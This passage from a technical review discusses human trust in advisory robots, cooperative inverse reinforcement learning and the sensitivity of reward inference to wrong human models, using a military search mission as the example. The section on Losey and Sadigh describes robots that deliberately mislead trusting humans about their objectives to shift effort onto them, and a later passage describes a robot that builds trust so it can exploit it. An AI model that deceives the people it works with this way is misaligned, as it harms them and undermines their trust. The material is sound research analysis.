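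The assumption that trust has one dimension is harder to defend. Webb and Hunt use a model that divides trust into capability, predictability and integrity. A soldier might think the robot's threat estimates are excellent and still suspect that it gives more weight to the schedule than to injuries. The Beta model adds v^f to beta whether advice fails because of a bad estimate or because the robot's priorities differ from the human's. A person who tells these failures apart is already reasoning about the robot's priorities.

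### A person who works out the robot's aims

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) analyses a two-player Markov game in which the human has to learn the robot's objective. Both players observe the state and act at the same time. A parameter θ_r describes the robot's objective and θ_h describes the human's. The robot knows both parameters, while the human knows only θ_h and updates a belief about θ_r after seeing what the robot does. In the search mission, the robot has to learn the human's objective instead.

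The robot's best strategy depends on how it models the human's belief. Losey and Sadigh compare four models:

- *Nash*: the robot acts as if the human already knew θ_r, and both play an equilibrium of the game.
- *Optimistic*: the robot assumes it can make the human believe in any objective it likes.
- *Bayesian*: the human realises that the robot may be acting to influence their belief, and allows for this.
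- *Trusting*: the human learns from the robot's actions but assumes that the robot behaves as it would if they knew its objective.

In one example, a robot and a human set a table over two rounds. In each round, either of them can bring up to two plates, but they cannot carry plates at the same time. Both earn 1 point for every plate on the table at the end, and whoever carries u plates in a round loses θ × u² points. The robot's θ (θ_r) is 0.2 and the human's (θ_h) is 0.25, so each is willing to bring all the plates but would rather the other did it.

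| Robot's model of the human | Robot brings | Human brings | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Bayesian, human has no idea of θ_r | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Bayesian, human expects a low θ_r | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting, with either expectation | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

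A second plate adds 1 point and takes away a further 3θ, so a robot that wasn't trying to mislead the human would stop at one plate only if θ_r were between 1/3 and 1. A trusting human who sees the robot bring one plate therefore concludes that carrying is hard for it, and brings two plates in the second round. By misleading the human, the robot gains 0.4, the human loses 2, and the table ends up with one plate fewer. A Bayesian human knows that any robot with θ_r between 1/7 and 1 would gain from the same trick. If they also expect θ_r to be low, seeing one plate doesn't convince them that carrying is hard for the robot, and the robot has to do the carrying.

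Assuming a fixed rule for how the trusting human learns turns the game into an MDP whose state contains the physical situation, the human's objective and the human's belief about the robot. Guo and colleagues reduce the search mission to an MDP in the same way, except that their state contains trust instead of a belief about the robot's aims.

Losey and Sadigh then simulated a robot and a human pushing a table towards a goal, each preferring to spend little effort. The robot that assumed a trusting human began by pulling the table away from the goal. The simulated human inferred that the robot gave the goal little weight compared with its own effort, and took over. Both the robot and the human had lower costs than under the Nash and optimistic strategies. But when the simulated human did not learn from the robot's actions, the pulling was wasted effort and both other strategies could do better.

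In their user study, ten volunteers balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot. One version of the robot always helped, and the other pushed the pendulum off balance at the start. People controlled the cart for a significantly larger share of the time with the disruptive version, although the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. On a seven-point scale of whether the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright, they rated the helpful version 5.60 and the disruptive one 3.45. Both versions had this goal, and people were about equally confident that they understood each one.

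The questionnaire shows that people inferred the robot's aims from its behaviour, and that these inferences could be wrong. The extra effort is weaker evidence, because a pendulum that keeps tipping over needs more work whatever someone believes about the robot. Losey and Sadigh wrote the disruptive strategy by hand, with their model as inspiration, so the study did not test the planner itself.

In the search mission, a person who understood the robot's aims would respond differently to its two recommendations. Suppose the robot has a better threat estimate than the drone and a health weight of 0.6, so it recommends the armoured robot only when its estimate is above 0.67. A person with a weight of 0.8 wants the armoured robot whenever the estimate is above 0.25, so they should always follow advice to use it. If the robot advises entering without it, they can infer only that the estimate is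 below 0.67, which may still be far too dangerous for them. The Michigan response models use a single trust level for both recommendations, so they cannot represent this person.

Such a person could also lose confidence in the robot before any advice fails. In the earlier example, a robot with a weight of 0.5 recommended using the armoured robot at a threat probability of 0.95 to gain trust, then recommended entering at 0.4. Someone who takes the first recommendation at face value infers that the robot's weight is above 0.51, which is false. From the second, they infer that it is below 0.71. If their own weight is 0.8, they now know that the robot is less cautious than they are and may ignore it, just when the plan was meant to benefit from the trust gained earlier.

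### A person who teaches the robot

People who know that a robot is learning from them may choose their actions to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a two-player Markov game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_h, a_r; θ), but only the human knows θ. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately.

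If the human and the robot could agree on their strategies in advance, finding the best pair of policies would mean solving a single-agent POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the state of the world and θ, and the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ.

A small example shows why a good teacher departs from expert behaviour. A human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, making two staples earns the human 1.02 and making one of each earns 1.00, so an expert would make two staples. A robot that took this as a preference for staples would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the human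 makes one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The expert demonstration went straight to the best location and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration visited several good locations. The robot used an ordinary IRL method in both cases but learned the rewards significantly better from the teaching demonstration.

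A robot can learn more still if it expects to be taught. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, describe a "pedagogic" human and a "pragmatic" robot. The human chooses action a_h with a probability proportional to

exp(kappa × Q(s, b, a_h, a_r; θ))

where b is the robot's current belief about θ, and Q is the total reward that the team can expect, including what it gains if the action improves that belief. The robot updates b by Bayes' rule using the same formula. Each player's behaviour now depends on the other's, so the solution is a fixed point at which the human's choices and the robot's interpretation of them are consistent.

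In one example, a human wants soup but the robot believes the goal is salad, so the human waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. With four possible recipes and a rationality coefficient of 5, simulated teams cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard IRL. With a coefficient of 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because the human's actions were too random for the robot to learn much from them.

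This solution requires the human to know what the robot currently believes. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, relaxes this requirement by simulating a human who estimates the robot's belief from its actions. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the estimate took about 260 steps to settle, far longer than a 40-site mission, and at 0.5 it never settled. It settled fastest at 10, in about 80 steps, but the robot learned the human's preferences better at 5. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational humans produce fewer actions that the robot can learn from. Neither they nor Fisac and colleagues tested their methods on people.

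### How teaching and testing affect the estimate

The Michigan estimator treats every rejection of advice as the person's own choice for the current site. If a person rejects advice in order to teach the robot, whether this makes the estimate wrong depends on how well the person understands the estimator.

In the earlier example, the robot considers health weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 equally likely, with a mean of 0.567. It recommends entering at a site with a threat probability of 0.2. A person with a weight of 0.8 slightly prefers to enter, but uses the armoured robot to show that they care about safety. This lowers their expected reward by 0.4 and moves the robot's estimate to 0.77, close to the true value.

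A person with a weight of 0.6 who finds the robot a little reckless and means to correct it slightly could easily make it much too cautious. Suppose they reject its advice to enter at two sites with a threat probability of 0.5, although entering is better for them at both. The robot's estimate of their weight rises to 0.78. It will now recommend the armoured robot above a threat probability of about 0.28, while this person wants that only above 0.67.

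People can also follow advice to find out how good it is. Suppose someone with a weight of 0.8 and a trust of 0.2 tests the robot by entering as advised at three sites with a threat probability of 0.7. Because their trust is low, the robot attributes most of this compliance to their preferences, and its estimate of the weight falls to 0.35. People have little reason to test the robot this way in the search mission, where they learn the outcome whether or not they follow the advice. They have more reason to in a task like Chen and colleagues' table clearing, where they learn the outcome only if they go along with the robot.

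Participants in the Michigan user studies probably seldom tried to teach the robot, because they did not know which strategy it was following and only the adaptive learner would have changed its goals in response. A soldier who had worked with an adaptive robot for months would know that it learns from rejections and could use them to teach it.

### When choices do not follow the softmax

Even people who ignore the robot's aims and do not try to teach it may choose differently from the softmax model, because they may misjudge probabilities, follow rules of thumb or still be learning the task. The important question is whether a small error in the model of human choice causes a small or a large error in the estimated reward weights.

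Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters. For any data set from a task with continuous actions, they construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because it changes the human's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set.

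Their second result is more reassuring:

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones. The bound holds if the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that its downward curvature is at least c everywhere. Improving the model of the human then lowers the bound on the error proportionally.

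The softmax part of the bounded rationality disuse model meets this condition for weights between 0 and 1, but the full model does not. As the health weight rises, advice to enter becomes less attractive, and the probability of following it falls and then levels off towards t, because trust alone can explain compliance. A curve with this shape is not concave, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover a person who sometimes defers to the robot, although the error may still be small.

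Hong and colleagues also tested simulated people who underestimated randomness, cared too much about immediate rewards or had not finished learning the task. In each case, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The inferred reward was more accurate when the assumed model was closer to the players' actual behaviour.

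Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, since two reward functions can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0 only when the two functions rank every policy the same way.

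This objection is weaker in the search mission, where the costs are fixed and the only unknown is one weight. A small error in that weight changes the recommended action only at sites where the two actions are nearly equally good. Suppose a person with a weight of 0.8 treats a threat probability of 0.1 as if it were 0.2. If the robot has the right kappa and sees many choices the person makes without advice at sites where the threat probability is 0.1, its estimate of the weight will approach 0.87. It would then recommend the armoured robot above a threat probability of 0.15 instead of 0.25, so its advice would be wrong only between those two values.

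Larger errors occur when the robot is wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows that in the most extreme case, the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. Suppose the armoured robot breaks down at a site with a threat probability of 0.9, and a person with a weight of 0.8 has to enter without it. If the adviser does not know about the breakdown, this looks like a rejection of its advice to use the armoured robot. In the three-weight example, the estimate falls from 0.567 to 0.35 after this one site.

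A wrong assumption about how far ahead people look can also seriously distort the inferred rewards. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared inference under the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumed a softmax. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and some kinds of irrationality even made the rewards easier to infer. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they do not see a better one further away. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

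According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that data on behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to learn a person's way of choosing along with their rewards, because some simple explanations that fit the data are badly wrong. In the search mission, for example, someone who reliably picks the better action makes the same choices as someone who reliably picks the worse one and has exactly the opposite rewards. The Michigan estimator rules out the second explanation by assuming that kappa is positive and that injuries and delays are bad. These assumptions are reasonable, but they have to come from outside the data.

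### Weights that change

Cooperative IRL treats θ as constant, and the Michigan estimator does the same with the health weight. Suppose a person with a weight of 0.8 uses the armoured robot at ten sites with a threat probability of 0.7. They then become impatient, their weight drops to 0.3, and they enter directly at the next ten similar sites. If they made all these choices without advice, the single weight that best fits all 20 choices is 0.59. The robot would still recommend the armoured robot whenever the threat probability was above 0.70, although this person no longer wants to use it at any site. After 30 direct entries, the best fit is still 0.52.

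Allowing for a small chance of change at every step, as Asmar and Kochenderfer do, would make the estimate respond faster. The robot could also ask the human directly. The literature review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* describes alignment as an iterative process in which the system may have to identify people's values again when they change. Webb and Hunt go further and argue that people should remain responsible for keeping the robot's goals in line with the team's values during the mission. A soldier could adjust a slider like the one in the Michigan studies whenever priorities changed.

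Advice could change a person's weights. Someone who repeatedly follows advice to wait for the armoured robot may get used to the delay. Their behaviour would then confirm the robot's estimate, although the robot's advice had helped to make it true. Participants in the user studies set the slider before each of three missions, so the existing data could show whether their stated preferences moved towards the weights of the robot they had just worked with.

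### Where the simple model is good enough

The simple model is practical. A fixed response rule and known trust gains keep the robot's planning problem small, whereas a robot that also tracked what the person believed about its aims would need a much larger state space. Fisac and colleagues point out that their solution is still intractable in general. Data are also scarce, and 40 choices are hardly enough to estimate a person's weights, rationality, teaching habits and theory of the robot all at once.

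There is also a theoretical argument for taking people's choices at face value. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a "literal" robot, which assumes people simply pursue their objective, with a "pedagogic" robot, which assumes they are teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a human who teaches does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a human who doesn't.

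The proof has two steps. First, by their definition, teaching never does worse than literal behaviour when the robot is literal, so a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal human. Second, the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that human. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human, and designers who don't know which kind of person they will get risk less with the literal robot. The proof doesn't cover the person with a weight of 0.6 who overcorrected, because their teaching made the robot's advice worse.

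Milli and Dragan tested this with data from 60 people who moved through a grid and lost points for stepping on tiles of certain colours. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would also receive the points that person earned. The literal robot was significantly more accurate with people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot was with people who weren't. Even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly. One reason may be that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach.

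They also show that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what they want. But if the robot knows how often a person will follow its advice at the remaining sites, it can plan well even if it is wrong about their reasons. The simple model is therefore easiest to defend for a short mission with familiar costs, working equipment and a person who has no reason to teach the robot or to suspect its aims.

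The estimated weight is less reliable when the robot reuses it in a different mission. Suppose someone uses the armoured robot whenever the drone's reading is above 0.5, without weighing injury against delay. With equal penalties for injury and delay, their choices look like those of a very consistent person with a health weight of 0.67, and a robot that assumes this will predict them well. If the penalty for injury then triples, the robot will predict that they use the armoured robot at any reading above 0.17, but at a reading of 0.3 this person will still go in without it.
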